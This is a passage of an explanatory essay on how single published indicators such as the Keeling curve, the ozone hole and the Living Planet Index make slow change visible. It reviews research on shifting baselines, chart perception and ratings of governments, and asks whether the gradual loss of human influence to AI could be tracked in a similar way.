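# Single indicators that make slow trends visible, and candidates for AI

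## What a single indicator is and why slow change needs one

An indicator is a published number or symbol, updated over time, that stands for a larger condition. The unemployment rate stands for the state of the job market, and the amount of carbon dioxide in the air stands for much of what people are doing to the climate. Indicators are especially useful when the condition changes too slowly for people to notice. A few have made such changes common knowledge, including the Keeling curve of carbon dioxide, the 2 °C limit on global warming, the Doomsday Clock and the Living Planet Index of wildlife. Whether artificial intelligence (AI) has, or could have, a comparable indicator is an open question.

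People can't notice the rise in carbon dioxide without a published number. The gas has no colour or smell and makes up about 0.04% of the air. Someone born in 1960 has breathed more of it in each decade since. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the United Nations agency for weather and climate, publishes a global average every year. WMO's *Greenhouse gas levels once again reach record high* (2026) gives the average for 2025 as 426.8 parts per million, or 153% of the level in 1750. The 1750 level was therefore about 279 parts per million, which no living person has breathed outdoors. A reader learns from one line how large the change is and where it started, which no one could know from memory.

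### The shifting baseline

Even when people can see the thing that is changing, they tend to lose track of where it began. The fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described this problem in his own profession in a 1995 paper, *Anecdotes and the shifting baseline syndrome of fisheries*. To judge how far a fish stock has declined, scientists need a baseline, a stock size that counts as normal. Pauly argued that each generation of scientists uses the stock sizes from the start of its career. Stocks have shrunk by the time the next generation starts, so its baseline is lower. As a result, experts ended up judging badly depleted fisheries against a baseline that was itself depleted.

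Suppose a fish stock shrinks by 2% a year. Over a scientist's 35-year career it falls by half, which a careful observer might well report. After three consecutive careers, about 12% of the original fish remain, yet no scientist has seen the stock fall by much more than half. A shifting baseline is the habit of judging change against recent experience, which makes slow change seem normal.

Pauly offered an argument and anecdotes. Others have since looked for the pattern in surveys, and Soga and Gaston (2024), in *Global synthesis indicates widespread occurrence of shifting baseline syndrome*, gathered 73 studies that compared older and younger people's views of their environment. The studies contained 77 separate measures, of which 64 pointed clearly one way or the other. In 55 of those 64, older people held the higher baseline or perceived more change. The tally ignores the size of the differences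 and their statistical significance, and about four fifths of the measures came from fishers, farmers and others who live off natural resources. Many of the studies asked people how much change they had perceived, and someone who has fished for forty years has had more change to see, so their answers are weaker evidence than answers to a direct question about what a normal catch looks like. The pattern seems to be common, but Soga and Gaston could not work out how strong it usually is.

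Voters who misjudge a trend cannot hold anyone to account for it. *Addressing environmental misperceptions for nature recovery* extends this point to improvements, because people can miss a recovery as well as a decline.

A written record is a partial remedy because its first entry doesn't change. The Living Planet Index compares every year with 1970, so a reader born in 2005 gets the same starting point as one born in 1940. But someone has to choose that starting point, and the baseline can already have shifted by then. An index that begins in 1970 leaves out any wildlife people had destroyed before that year.

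### Four kinds of indicator

Davis, Kingsbury and Merry (2012) concede in *Indicators as a Technology of Global Governance* that the word "indicator" has no agreed meaning, then define it as a named collection of ranked data that simplifies a complex social phenomenon so that people can compare and evaluate. In their example, a census table showing how many people are under 15, between 15 and 64, and over 64 is not yet an indicator. It becomes one when someone divides the combined number of young and old by the number in between and calls the result the "dependency ratio". The name implies that there is such a thing as dependency and that this fraction measures it. The definition at the start of this section also includes symbols with no data set behind them, but both definitions involve naming and simplifying.

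Simplifying makes an indicator more salient, meaning that it draws and holds attention more readily, but it also hides uncertainty. Davis and colleagues borrow the term "uncertainty absorption" for what happens when people pass on the conclusion they drew from some evidence instead of the evidence itself. They leave out their doubts, so the number looks more certain the more it is passed on.

One way to sort indicators is to ask what has to happen before the published value moves.

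| Kind | Model case | What moves it |
|---|---|---|
| Direct measurement | The Keeling curve, a record of carbon dioxide in the air | The air changes |
| Threshold on a scale: a value on a continuous scale that people treat as a limit | 2 °C of warming above the pre-industrial climate | Warming brings the world nearer to the limit; only a decision moves the limit itself |
| Symbol set by expert judgement | The Doomsday Clock, whose hands show how close a panel thinks the world is to catastrophe | The panel changes its mind |
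| Composite index: one number made by scaling, weighting and averaging several measures | The Living Planet Index, an average of trends in wildlife populations | Any of the populations changes, or the compilers change the data or the weights |

The Keeling curve is the simplest of these indicators. Monroe's *The Keeling Curve* describes it as a daily record. Each reading depends on little besides the air, an instrument and the people who maintain it.

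Composite indices cause the most argument. The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators*, a widely used manual from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) and the OECD, describes two camps. Aggregators think a summary figure can capture something real and win the attention of the media, and so of policymakers. Non-aggregators would publish only the separate measures, because they regard the weights used to combine them as arbitrary. More data will not settle this, because a weight expresses how much the compiler thinks one thing matters relative to another, and two competent compilers can disagree. The problem is milder for the Living Planet Index, which combines only population trends, than for an index that combines schooling with income.

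The ozone hole is harder to classify because it combines a measurement, a threshold and a symbol. Ozone high in the atmosphere absorbs ultraviolet light, and every southern spring chlorine and bromine compounds destroy much of it over Antarctica. Scientists publish the area of the region where ozone is below 220 Dobson units (the standard unit for the amount of ozone overhead). According to NASA's *Ozonewatch 2022* (2023), they chose this threshold because historical observations over Antarctica contain no lower values before 1979, and because direct measurements link lower values to chlorine and bromine. The "hole" is also a symbol, because it is really a region of thinner ozone, as NASA's *Maximum Ozone Hole Extent (1980-2004)* makes clear.

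By the test in the table, the ozone hole's area is still a direct measurement, because it grows when ozone falls and doesn't depend on a panel's judgment or a negotiation. Unlike the 2 °C limit, the line at 220 Dobson units only marks the hole's edge, and no government has promised to stay on one side of it. Few real indicators are purely of one type, and it helps to know which part of a mixed one matters most.

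### Noticed, understood, accurate, acted on

People often call an indicator successful without saying in what sense. It can succeed in four ways: many people know of it, people who see it understand roughly what the number means, it is accurate, or people act differently because of it. Each of these can happen without the others.

For a year and a half, satellite readings recorded the ozone hole without serving as an indicator of it. In October 1983 the number of suspiciously low ozone readings from a NASA satellite jumped. According to RealClimate (2017), a blog by climate scientists, the satellite team investigated the jump, suspecting the sensor first, as one normally would. The only public real-time ground readings from Antarctica came from the South Pole and showed about 300 Dobson units, which cast doubt on the satellite readings. The British Antarctic Survey had its own readings, but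 outsiders had no access to them. Scientists at large learned of the hole in May 1985, when Joseph Farman and two colleagues published the British data.

The Living Planet Index has the opposite problem, because many people have seen its headline figure and misunderstood it. The widely covered figure is a 73% average decline between 1970 and 2022. *A 73% average decline in wildlife populations* (Ritchie, 2026) lists the ways journalists misreport it: that the world has lost 73% of its wildlife, that 73% of species are declining, or that 73% have gone extinct. The figure is an average across 35,803 studied populations, of which exactly half were declining and the rest were stable or growing.

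The carbon dioxide record is accurate and famous, but carbon dioxide levels are still rising. Emissions might have risen faster without the record, but attention alone has plainly not been enough to stop levels from rising. Governments did act on the ozone hole, even though its name is not strictly accurate. In 1987, two years after the British paper, they agreed in the Montreal Protocol to control the chemicals responsible. The order of events does not show how much the ozone hole contributed to that agreement. The Doomsday Clock cannot be checked for accuracy because there is no instrument reading to compare it with.

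### What to ask of an indicator

Six qualities affect how much an indicator can achieve. The most basic is construct validity, which is how well a measure captures what its makers say it measures. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes a construct as a theoretical quantity that, unlike a person's height, nobody can measure directly. Intelligence and the health of nature are both constructs. The idea of construct validity comes from psychological testing. To check for it, researchers can ask whether a test covers all the important parts of the construct, whether it predicts later performance, and whether its results agree with other tests of the same construct and differ from tests of something else.

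*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of poor construct validity, where a test doesn't measure what it is meant to. Some tests of AI models reuse questions from a school mathematics exam that forbids calculators. The examiners chose numbers that are easy to work with, so a high score is poor evidence of skill at arithmetic with harder numbers. The paper reviewed 445 AI benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) and found that only 53.4% came with any evidence of construct validity.

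Even when measured accurately, the ozone hole's area in a single year is a poor indicator of how well the ozone layer is recovering. The 2026 hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring, according to the analysis in *NOAA, NASA rank 2026 ozone hole among 10 largest on record* (2026) from CIRES, a research institute at the University of Colorado Boulder. The cause was weather, an unusually strong ring of polar winds, and the scientists still expect the ozone layer to recover later this century.

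Comparability over time means that this year's value and an old one measure the same thing in the same way. The Living Planet Index showed a 69% decline in its 2022 edition and 73% in both 2024 and 2026, but Ritchie explains that almost none of the difference reflects recent events. The compilers had added populations and, after 2022, left out non-native species, which shifted the whole line, including the values for earlier decades. Davis and colleagues warn that an indicator's constant name may hide such changes in what underlies it.

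Legibility is the chance that an ordinary reader will draw the right conclusion from the number without a guide. The OECD notes that composite indices are easier to take in than a page of separate measures, but users often misinterpret them because they cannot see how the indices are constructed.

A publisher is independent if it gains nothing from the number going one way rather than the other. A publisher with an interest in the result has to work harder to be believed. WWF, a conservation organisation, publishes the Living Planet Index with the Zoological Society of London, and a critic can suspect any conservation body of preferring a frightening figure. That suspicion is not evidence of error, and WWF states in its summary of the latest results, in *Living Planet Report 2026* (2026), that about half of the populations are stable or increasing.

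An indicator should be hard to game once anything depends on its value, because a measure tends to stop being a good measure when people use it as a target (Goodhart's law). The measured global carbon dioxide level is hard to lower without changing how much carbon dioxide is in the air. A composite index is easier to game, and JRC lists as one drawback that people can misuse an opaque index to support a policy they already favour.

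Last, an indicator should be linked to something people can do. For ozone the link was direct, because certain chemicals destroyed it and governments could restrict them. For carbon dioxide the link is slower. About half of each year's emissions stay in the air, according to WMO, and the gas lasts so long that it will affect the climate for decades and even centuries. A country that cuts its emissions this year will not see the effect in the carbon dioxide curve.

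### Slow change from AI

AI capabilities have moved fast, but some of the consequences that worry researchers would arrive slowly. The main example is gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation. A firm might let a model screen its job applicants, and a ministry might let one draft its replies to the public. Each step looks minor compared with the one before, and people who start work afterwards treat the arrangement as normal, much as Pauly's young scientists did with the fish stocks they first saw. Human influence is harder to measure than carbon dioxide because it is a construct that no instrument can measure directly. Capability is somewhat easier to measure, and METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, already publishes a chart of how long a task AI models can complete. But a model's ability to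 do a job doesn't show what share of decisions people have stopped making. If nobody records that share now, later generations will have only their own recent experience to compare it with.

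## What the evidence says about seeing a trend and acting on it

A record with a fixed first entry is useful only if the people who look at it see how much has changed and some of them act on it. Research rarely covers both steps. Psychologists have tested whether people see the change, mostly in short experiments with charts that measure opinions but not later actions. Political scientists have studied whether people act, mostly through ratings of governments, without examining how anyone read the published grades.

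### A lake that stops freezing

A cold town's winters can warm by a few degrees over eighty years without any one year standing out. People remember whether the local lake froze, though that is a cruder measure than the average temperature. *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (Liu, Snell and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the cruder measure makes the trend easier to see. Participants were told about Townsville, a fictional town known for cold winters and skating on its lake, and then each saw one chart covering 1939 to 2019. Roughly half saw the average temperature of each winter, and the others saw only whether the lake had frozen completely each year.

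The comparison is fair only if both charts contain an equally strong trend, so the researchers generated 18 pairs of charts by computer and matched the correlation between value and year within each pair. The correlations ranged from 0.1, where noise nearly hides the trend, to 0.7. Every chart changed gradually, with no sudden breaks.

Participants rated how much climate change had affected Townsville, from 1 to 10. The team recruited 799 people in the United States and analysed 766, after dropping those who failed an attention check or looked at the chart for under two seconds. The lake group gave an average rating of 7.5 and the temperature group 6.6. The gap is 0.40 standard deviations (Cohen's d), with a 95% confidence interval of 0.26 to 0.54. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a random member of the lake group would give a higher rating than a random member of the temperature group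 about 61% of the time. The difference is modest, and both averages were above the middle of the scale.

Participants also rated how much the town's temperature had changed. The average rating was 6.6 among people who had seen the temperatures and 7.3 among people who had seen only the lake chart. The lake group was guessing about temperatures it had never seen, so its higher rating is not evidence of better understanding. There is also no correct answer to how "affected" a fictional town is. The lake chart made the change stand out more, but we can't tell from the experiment whether it made anyone more accurate.

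Liu and colleagues replicated the result several times. It held with 440 new participants, and again when they added a trendline to the temperature chart in case people had missed the rise. In another version, both charts raised ratings above those of a group that saw no climate data, and the lake chart raised them more. The team also used real records from five lakes that freeze only in some winters. Among 235 people, ratings averaged 7.8 for the freezing charts and 6.7 for the temperature charts, a gap of 0.49 standard deviations. But the team had picked those lakes for their strong freezing trends, so the temperature trends may have been weaker, which could explain some of the gap.

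Their explanation is that a yes-or-no record makes a gradual change look sudden. They asked another 392 people whether they could see a "changepoint", a marked break from the usual pattern. In the lake group 73% saw one, against 56% in the temperature group, although neither chart contained a break. The lake group also agreed more closely on the year. Across both groups, people who saw a break rated the impact of climate change at 7.6, and the rest at 6.7. This last comparison is weaker evidence because people were not randomly assigned to see a break, and those already inclined to see a large impact may have been more likely to see one.

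A statistical model turned out to be prone to the same illusion. It assumes a single break at some unknown year *i*, treats every year as equally likely beforehand, and then works out

P(break at *i* | data) ∝ P(data up to *i* | old pattern) × P(data after *i* | new pattern).

The model describes temperatures by an average and a spread around it. A slow drift can go unnoticed within that spread because a mild winter looks like ordinary variation. A freezing record has no separate spread, only a chance of freezing. When frozen years become less frequent, the most obvious explanation is that this chance has changed, so the model assigns more of its probability to a few particular years as the time of the change.

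Emotion might also matter, since people may find the loss of skating on a lake sadder than a higher average temperature. The researchers tested this with 200 people by relabelling the same points "above 29 °F" and "below 29 °F". The new labels made some difference when the trend was faint but little when it was clear.

One chart attracts more attention partly because it suggests a jump that never happened. Liu and colleagues acknowledge the risk of distortion and recommend showing both kinds of chart where possible. They did not measure lasting concern or behaviour. The task took about two minutes and paid 40 cents, and they don't know whether the effect would last with repeated viewing. In *Informing the Boiling Frog*, their plain-language account, they describe noticing a trend as a first step and leave whether people act on it to future work.

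### Five years to get used to the weather

Pauly's fisheries scientists lost their baseline over a generation, but people seem to lose their baseline for weather much faster. *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception* (Moore, Obradovich and colleagues, 2019) uses 2.18 billion geolocated tweets posted in the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016. The researchers counted the tweets about weather in each county each week and compared the temperature with the county's average for the same week in 1981–1990. Some counties had recently had years of weather unlike the 1980s and others had not, so the researchers could test whether people who had experienced more unusual weather tweeted about it less.

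In the cold part of the year, people commented more on the weather when a week was 3 °C colder than its 1980s average, but not in places where that week had been equally cold for more than five years in a row. Moore and colleagues estimate that people judge the weather against what they experienced two to eight years earlier, with the years from two to four counting most. In hot, humid weeks the extra comment faded even sooner, though those estimates are less precise.

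To test whether people had stopped mentioning the weather because they had adapted to it, the researchers used software to score the mood of posts that did not mention weather. Mood was worse in weeks of extreme temperature, even after five to ten years of exposure, so people had stopped remarking on conditions that still made them unhappy.

The researchers then applied this moving baseline to climate projections for a future with very high emissions. By 2100, the United States becomes far hotter than it was in 1981–2010. But throughout the projections, temperatures stay only slightly above what people at the time would regard as normal, and on average 26% of years feel cooler than expected.

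Posts are only a rough guide to perception, because they record what people think worth mentioning, which may differ from what they believe about the climate. The data also cover less than three years, so the study compares places with different histories rather than following the same people as they adjust. It looks only at average temperatures, and Moore and colleagues suggest that storms, floods and wildfires may be harder to get used to.

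### Quantities that double

Other trends are hard to judge because they grow by multiplication. A quantity that doubles every year goes from 1 to 32 in five years and to 1,024 in ten. People tend to extend such a curve as if it rose by the same amount each year, and so they guess too low, an error that psychologists call exponential growth bias. Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022), in *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, had 521 people extend trends in scatterplots. Participants did well with straight lines, so the trouble is not with extending trends in general. (People also misread stocks and flows, for example by expecting carbon dioxide to fall as soon as emissions do.)

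The usual remedy is a logarithmic axis, on which equal distances stand for equal ratios. The gap from 10 to 100 is as tall as the gap from 100 to 1,000, and steady doubling appears as a straight line. Newspapers used these axes widely in the first months of COVID-19, so researchers could test them on data people cared about.

In *The scale of COVID-19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences*, Romano, Sotis and colleagues (2020) showed about 2,000 US residents a graph of the national death toll up to 18 April 2020. Half saw it on a linear axis and half on a logarithmic one. One question was whether deaths had increased more between 31 March and 6 April or between 6 and 12 April. *The public doesn't understand logarithmic graphs often used to portray COVID-19*, by the same researchers, reports that 83.79% of the linear group answered correctly, compared with 40.66% of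 the logarithmic group, which is below the 50% expected from choosing between the two weeks at random. The later week had more deaths but a smaller percentage increase, so the logarithmic line was flatter there, and many people evidently took this to mean fewer deaths. On a similar question about an invented disease, the regression results imply that about 10% of the logarithmic group and 92% of the linear group were right.

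Participants also forecast the death toll for 25 April, which turned out to be 54,256. The linear group's average forecast was 63,429 and the logarithmic group's was 71,250. Both averages were too high, although the usual bias is to guess too low. The logarithmic group's average was further off, but the two groups were about equally confident in their answers.

The evidence that the axis changed attitudes is much weaker. The linear group was slightly more worried about the health crisis, but the difference is not significant at the 5% level until the researchers add statistical controls. Before the controls, the two groups gave nearly the same answers about closing businesses, reopening dates, masks and a tax to pay for masks. Some of the controls measure how well people understood the charts, which depended partly on which chart they saw. Adjusting for something the treatment changed removes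 much of the protection against bias that random assignment gave the comparison.

Other experiments differ on whether a logarithmic axis changes people's attitudes. *Logarithmic Axis Graphs Distort Lay Judgment* (Ryan and Evers, 2020) found that logarithmic charts led people to see COVID-19 as less dangerous and to support intervention less, and that education reduced these effects but did not remove them. A Canadian study that Romano and colleagues cite found that the choice of axis made no difference to support for confinement.

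The results on understanding also depend on the questions used. A reader of Romano and colleagues' summary objected that the study's questions asked about changes over a single week, which suits a linear chart, and that the logarithmic axis had no marks between 10,000 and 100,000. The researchers replied that they could not rule out a better result for the logarithmic version with other questions or another chart.

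*Is my visualization better than yours?* (2023) supports this. The researchers showed 95 Lithuanian students invented case counts for Spain, Finland and the Czech Republic, plotted on one of the two kinds of axis, and asked them to read values off the chart and predict later ones.

| Task | Correct, linear axis | Correct, logarithmic axis |
|---|---|---|
| Read the number of cases on one day | 86% | 42% |
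| Say which of two periods had the larger rise | 95% | 42% |
| Say how the gap between two countries changed | 93% | 54% |
| Say which country's path a third would follow | 60% | 96% |

Many of the students who misread the single value had read a point halfway between 100 and 1,000 as about 500. On a logarithmic axis, the halfway point is the square root of 100 × 1,000, or about 316. When the students forecast a number, those with the linear chart guessed too low and those with the logarithmic chart guessed too high. Computer science students did no better than language students at first, but they gained more from a two-slide lesson. Their accuracy on the single value rose from 35% to 89%, while the language students' rose from 50% to 58%.

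Familiarity with logarithms may not help much either. *Lost in Magnitudes* (2024) compared ways to chart very large ranges and found little or no correlation between this familiarity and performance. It also found that two alternative designs worked better than the logarithmic axis for judging ratios.

For a quantity that grows exponentially, a linear chart makes amounts easier to read and a logarithmic one makes future growth easier to judge. Publishing both seems sensible, and Romano and colleagues suggest it as a minimum, though they did not test the two side by side. Wording can also help. *Is my visualization better than yours?* cites an experiment in which people made smaller errors when researchers described growth by its doubling time instead of its percentage rate.

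### Grades for governments

Much of the evidence that a published rating can change what governments do comes from research on human trafficking. Since 2001 the US State Department has published an annual report on other countries' efforts against trafficking. The report puts each country in Tier 1 (the best), Tier 2 or Tier 3, and in 2004 the department added a watch list between the lower two. Kelley and Simmons (2015), in *Politics by Number*, examined whether countries in the report were more likely to make trafficking a crime. They counted a country as having done so only if its law covered both sex and labour trafficking, of men, women and children, with minimum sentences of three to five years.

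The data run from 2000 to 2011. The model estimates how different factors change the chance that a country without such a law will pass one in a given year. Countries in the report were about 3.6 to 3.9 times as likely to pass one as countries outside it. The estimates by grade, again compared with countries outside the report, were as follows.

| Grade | Likelihood of criminalising trafficking in a given year |
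|---|---|
| Tier 1 | 2.6 to 3.4 times |
| Tier 2 | 1.7 to 1.9 times (too uncertain to rule out no effect) |
| Watch list | 4.6 to 4.9 times |
| Tier 3 | 7.2 to 8.2 times |

The jump between Tier 2 and the watch list fits the idea that a visible line between acceptable and unacceptable adds pressure. A first fall to the watch list or below roughly doubled the yearly chance of a new law, but not until the third year. The high figure for Tier 1 is more surprising. Kelley and Simmons suggest that top-rated governments wanted to keep their grade, but those governments might have legislated anyway.

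That kind of selection is the main worry about the study. Until 2009 the State Department included only countries for which it had reliable information and evidence of more than 100 trafficking cases. Kelley and Simmons found no sign that it picked easy targets, since the countries with poor grades tended to be less democratic and more corrupt. They controlled for civil liberties, women's share of parliament, neighbouring countries' laws and ratification of the United Nations protocol of 2000, which requires its parties to criminalise trafficking. The result held when they left out the European Union and when they left out the report's first four years. They still say that their statistics cannot settle causation. Another problem is that they took some of their information on countries' laws from the same US reports, which may have covered rated countries more fully.

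US aid doesn't seem to explain the result. The grades have affected eligibility for aid since 2004, but waivers made sanctions rare, and aid had little effect on its own. Kelley and Simmons think ratings work by mobilising people inside the country, embarrassing the officials responsible and prompting outsiders such as investors to react. After Honduras got a Tier 2 rating in 2004, the newspaper *El Heraldo* called on the government to do better. When Pakistan moved up from the watch list, its Interior Ministry issued a press release crediting the minister.

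The study did not test whether trafficking fell, and passing a law is easier than enforcing it. Kelley and Simmons describe the tier system as "hardly scientific" and accept that it may miss governments that comply only selectively. An indicator can therefore change behavior without being especially accurate, which gives its publisher a good deal of power.

### Doing Business and Goodhart's law

Kelley and Simmons name the World Bank's *Doing Business* ranking as another indicator that might exert this kind of pressure. It did, and its history illustrates what can follow. The Bank published the first *Doing Business* report in 2003, added an overall country ranking in the 2006 edition and eventually covered 190 economies. It asked local lawyers and other experts how many steps and days and how much money a standard firm would need to do things like register, get a building permit or connect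 to the electricity grid. It combined the answers into scores and ranked the countries.

Governments began to aim at the rank itself. In 2012 Vladimir Putin signed a decree ordering that Russia rise from 120th place to 50th by 2015 and 20th by 2018. Russia ranked 28th in the last edition.

Goodhart's law is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who put forward a version of it in 1975 when writing about monetary policy. It also applies to rankings. The number of days it takes to register a firm is a reasonable guide to how a country treats business as long as nobody is aiming at it, because an efficient administration tends to be quick at registration and at much else. Once a country's rank depends on the number, its government can improve the number directly. It might open a fast counter in the largest city for exactly the kind of firm in the questionnaire, and change nothing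 else. The score then rises but is no longer a good guide to the rest of the administration. Some of the reforms will still be worth having, but nobody can tell from the score alone whether it rose because of those or because of narrow changes like the fast counter.

The people who compile a ranking can also come under pressure to change it. The World Bank suspended *Doing Business* in August 2020 after finding irregularities in two editions' data for China, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Azerbaijan. The law firm WilmerHale, which the Bank hired to investigate, reported in September 2021 that staff had altered China's data for the 2018 edition under pressure from the Bank's leadership. The changes kept China at 78th, when it would otherwise have fallen to 85th. The Bank's chief executive at the time disputed the findings about her role. The Bank ended the series the same month.

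The leadership had a motive, because the Bank was then asking its members, including China, to support a capital increase. An organisation that depends on the countries it grades will find it hard to give them bad grades. Independence matters more as an indicator becomes more influential, because people have more reason to alter the results.

### When a number changes conduct

Kelley and Simmons expect a rating to have most influence when a respected body repeats it regularly, compares parties with each other and publicises the results widely. It also helps if the subject already carries moral weight and if there is a clear threshold nobody wants to fall below. The chart experiments also suggest that clear thresholds help, since people noticed more readily that a lake had stopped freezing than that temperatures were slowly rising. But a threshold can mislead people about how sudden a change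 was, and it gives governments a precise target.

The trafficking ratings also had the advantage of grading individual governments, which could pass the law themselves. A particular minister might suffer if the government didn't pass it. The next report came out within a year or so, soon enough for the same minister to take the credit.

Global risks mostly lack these features. No minister is responsible for the world's carbon dioxide level, and a country that cuts its emissions bears the cost while everyone shares the benefit. A clear threshold may still help countries coordinate, though in an experimental game by the economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg, it helped only when players knew where the threshold was. Limiting AI capability presents the same difficulty, because several companies in more than one country are raising it at once and each can cite the others as a reason to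 continue.

Publishers can avoid this problem by grading each country or company on its own contribution. The indicator would then be closer to the conditions under which the trafficking ratings seem to have worked. But everyone graded would also have a reason to raise their score in the easiest way available, and perhaps to pressure whoever compiles it. The global carbon dioxide level is mostly free of that pressure because it doesn't grade any particular country or company, but for the same reason none of them has to answer for it.

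## The Keeling curve, a direct measurement

The Keeling curve, the most famous record of the carbon dioxide level, also has a safeguard against error. Two organisations measure the level independently at an observatory on Mauna Loa, a volcano in Hawaii. Charles David Keeling, a chemist at the Scripps Institution of Oceanography in California, began the record in March 1958, and Scripps still maintains it. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the US agency for weather and oceans, has taken its own measurements there since 1974.

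### From air to a number

For most of the record's history, the instrument was an infrared gas analyser. Tans and Thoning (2008), in *How we measure background CO2 levels on Mauna Loa*, explain how NOAA used one. A pump draws air slowly through a small tube with a window at each end. Infrared light passes in one window and out the other to a detector, which turns it into a voltage. Carbon dioxide absorbs infrared light, so the more of the gas in the tube, the less light reaches the detector.

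The voltage alone doesn't give the concentration of carbon dioxide, because absorption depends on how many molecules of the gas are in the tube, and that number changes with temperature and pressure even if the composition of the air stays the same. Water vapour also dilutes the other gases. Air with 372 parts per million (ppm) of carbon dioxide when dry has only about 361 ppm when water vapour makes up 3% of it. The station therefore freezes the water out before measuring and reports the number of carbon dioxide molecules per million molecules of dry air.

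To convert voltages into ppm, the station used reference gases, which were dry air with a known carbon dioxide content, stored in cylinders. Each hour the analyser spent 45 minutes on outside air and then five minutes on each of three reference gases. In one example these contained 370.50, 379.93 and 389.72 ppm. A curve fitted through the three resulting voltages gave a value in ppm for any voltage in that range.

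If a reference gas had the wrong value, every reading would be wrong. About once a day, staff ran another cylinder of known content through the analyser as if it were an unknown sample, to check whether the analyser measured it correctly. They also sent cylinders back for recalibration before the gas ran out. Because the station keeps the raw voltages, staff could correct old readings if a cylinder turned out to have drifted.

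All the cylinders trace back to 15 primary standards. To determine how much carbon dioxide is in a primary standard, scientists freeze the gas out of a sample and measure its pressure, temperature and volume. The scale therefore depends on basic physical quantities, unlike METR's chart of AI capability, which is based on how long tasks take people.

In April 2019 NOAA switched to a laser instrument, described in an updated version of *How CO2 is Measured* (Tans and Thoning, 2008). It measures how quickly laser light fades as it bounces between mirrors, at one wavelength that carbon dioxide absorbs and one that it doesn't. NOAA still calibrates the instrument with reference gases on the same scale, so readings from before and after the switch are comparable.

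### Choosing the air

In most places, a carbon dioxide reading depends heavily on what is nearby. Tans and Thoning give the example of a television tower in a Wisconsin forest, where carbon dioxide near the ground rises sharply at sunset because photosynthesis stops while plants and soils go on releasing the gas. Keeling wanted air that represented much of the Northern Hemisphere. The Mauna Loa observatory stands at 3,400 metres, with miles of bare lava around it. Keeling recalled in *Influence of Mauna Loa* that the decision to work at such a remote site had not been easy.

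Some of the air at the observatory is still unsuitable. Plants lower down the island remove carbon dioxide during the day, and warm winds carry the depleted air up the slope. At night the wind usually reverses and sometimes brings gas from the volcano's own crater. NOAA filters the readings with fixed rules. It excludes the hours from 11 a.m. to 7 p.m., when the upslope wind is most likely to affect the readings. It also excludes hours when the readings vary too much (a standard deviation above 0.30 ppm) and most hours whose average differs from the previous hour's by more than 0.25 ppm. Well-mixed air from far away changes only gradually, so sudden changes suggest a local source. In 2014, 3,323 of 8,760 hours (38%) passed these rules.

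The record comes from a volcano and leaves out most of the hours, so it is reasonable to want to check it. NOAA publishes the hourly averages it leaves out, with the reason for each, which lets anyone recalculate the record under different rules. Scripps also has its own instruments, calibration and method of selecting air. Between 1974 and 2019, the monthly averages from the two programmes differed by only 0.07 ppm on average, according to Tans and Thoning, while the CO2 level rose by about 80 ppm.

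The site also represents the wider atmosphere well. Its average for 2025 was within 1 ppm of WMO's global figure.

### A saw-tooth on a rising line

Keeling's first reading, on 29 March 1958, was 313 ppm. Within two years he could see the carbon dioxide level rising and falling with the seasons, in almost the same pattern each year, as Air & Space Magazine's *The Enduring Climate Legacy of Mauna Loa* describes. Most of the world's land is in the Northern Hemisphere, where plants absorb carbon dioxide as they grow in spring and summer. In autumn and winter, decaying plants return much of it to the air. The level therefore peaks in May, falls until early autumn and then climbs again, which gives the curve its saw-tooth shape.

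The seasonal swing is larger than the rise in any single year, so a month is best compared with the same month a year earlier. NOAA's monthly average fell from 432.3 ppm in May 2026 to 429.12 ppm in July, but the July average was still higher than the 427.87 ppm that NOAA's *Trends in CO2* reports for July 2025. NOAA also publishes a version of the curve with the average seasonal cycle removed.

Annual averages also remove the saw-tooth. Olson (2026), in *CO2 is piling up faster every decade*, uses NOAA's data to chart their rise from 316 ppm in 1959 to 427 ppm in 2025, with every year higher than the one before. Scripps measured a peak of 432.00 ppm in May 2026 (UC San Diego, *Annual Carbon Dioxide Peak Reaches 432 Parts per Million*, 2026). Both programmes found an increase of 1.8 ppm over May 2025.

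Because the Keeling curve rises every year, the speed of the rise is more informative than the new record each May, but it is harder to see. The CO2 level rose by about 0.88 ppm a year in the 1960s, 2.41 in the 2010s and 2.63 so far in the 2020s. To show this acceleration, Olson plots each decade from zero on the same axes, so later decades appear as steeper lines.

### From a journal article to the White House

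Keeling published his first results in 1960, in a paper on the concentration and isotopes of carbon dioxide in the air. He described the seasonal cycle and reported that at the South Pole, where he also had instruments, the level had risen over about two years. The rise was close to what he would have expected if all the carbon dioxide from fossil fuels had stayed in the air. Longer records showed that only about half of it stays there, so two years of data were enough to detect the rise but not to measure its rate reliably.

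In February 1965 President Lyndon Johnson told Congress that burning fossil fuels was steadily increasing the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. That November his science advisers published *Restoring the Quality of Our Environment*, a long report on pollution with an appendix on carbon dioxide. Keeling was one of the appendix's five authors, and his measurements were its main evidence that the level was rising. Keeling and his co-authors expected an increase of about 25% by 2000, which they thought might be enough to change the climate noticeably. They did not recommend burning less fuel, and the only countermeasure they discussed was spreading reflective particles over the sea so that the water would absorb less sunlight.

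The general public learned of the curve much later. Al Gore, who had encountered Keeling's data as a student at Harvard in the 1960s, showed the curve in the 2006 film *An Inconvenient Truth*. The Last Word on Nothing's *Behind the Curve* mentions a brass plaque of it at Mauna Loa and a display in the National Academies building in Washington, next to Darwin's finches and the structure of DNA. Teachers also use it. In Legal Planet's *Touched by the Keeling Curve* (2025), a professor of environmental law describes crying at the board while telling a class how Keeling made the record.

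Politicians can admire the curve without accepting any particular policy. President George W. Bush gave Keeling the National Medal of Science in 2002, the year after he rejected the Kyoto Protocol, the first treaty to set binding national limits on greenhouse gas emissions.

### Paying for a long record

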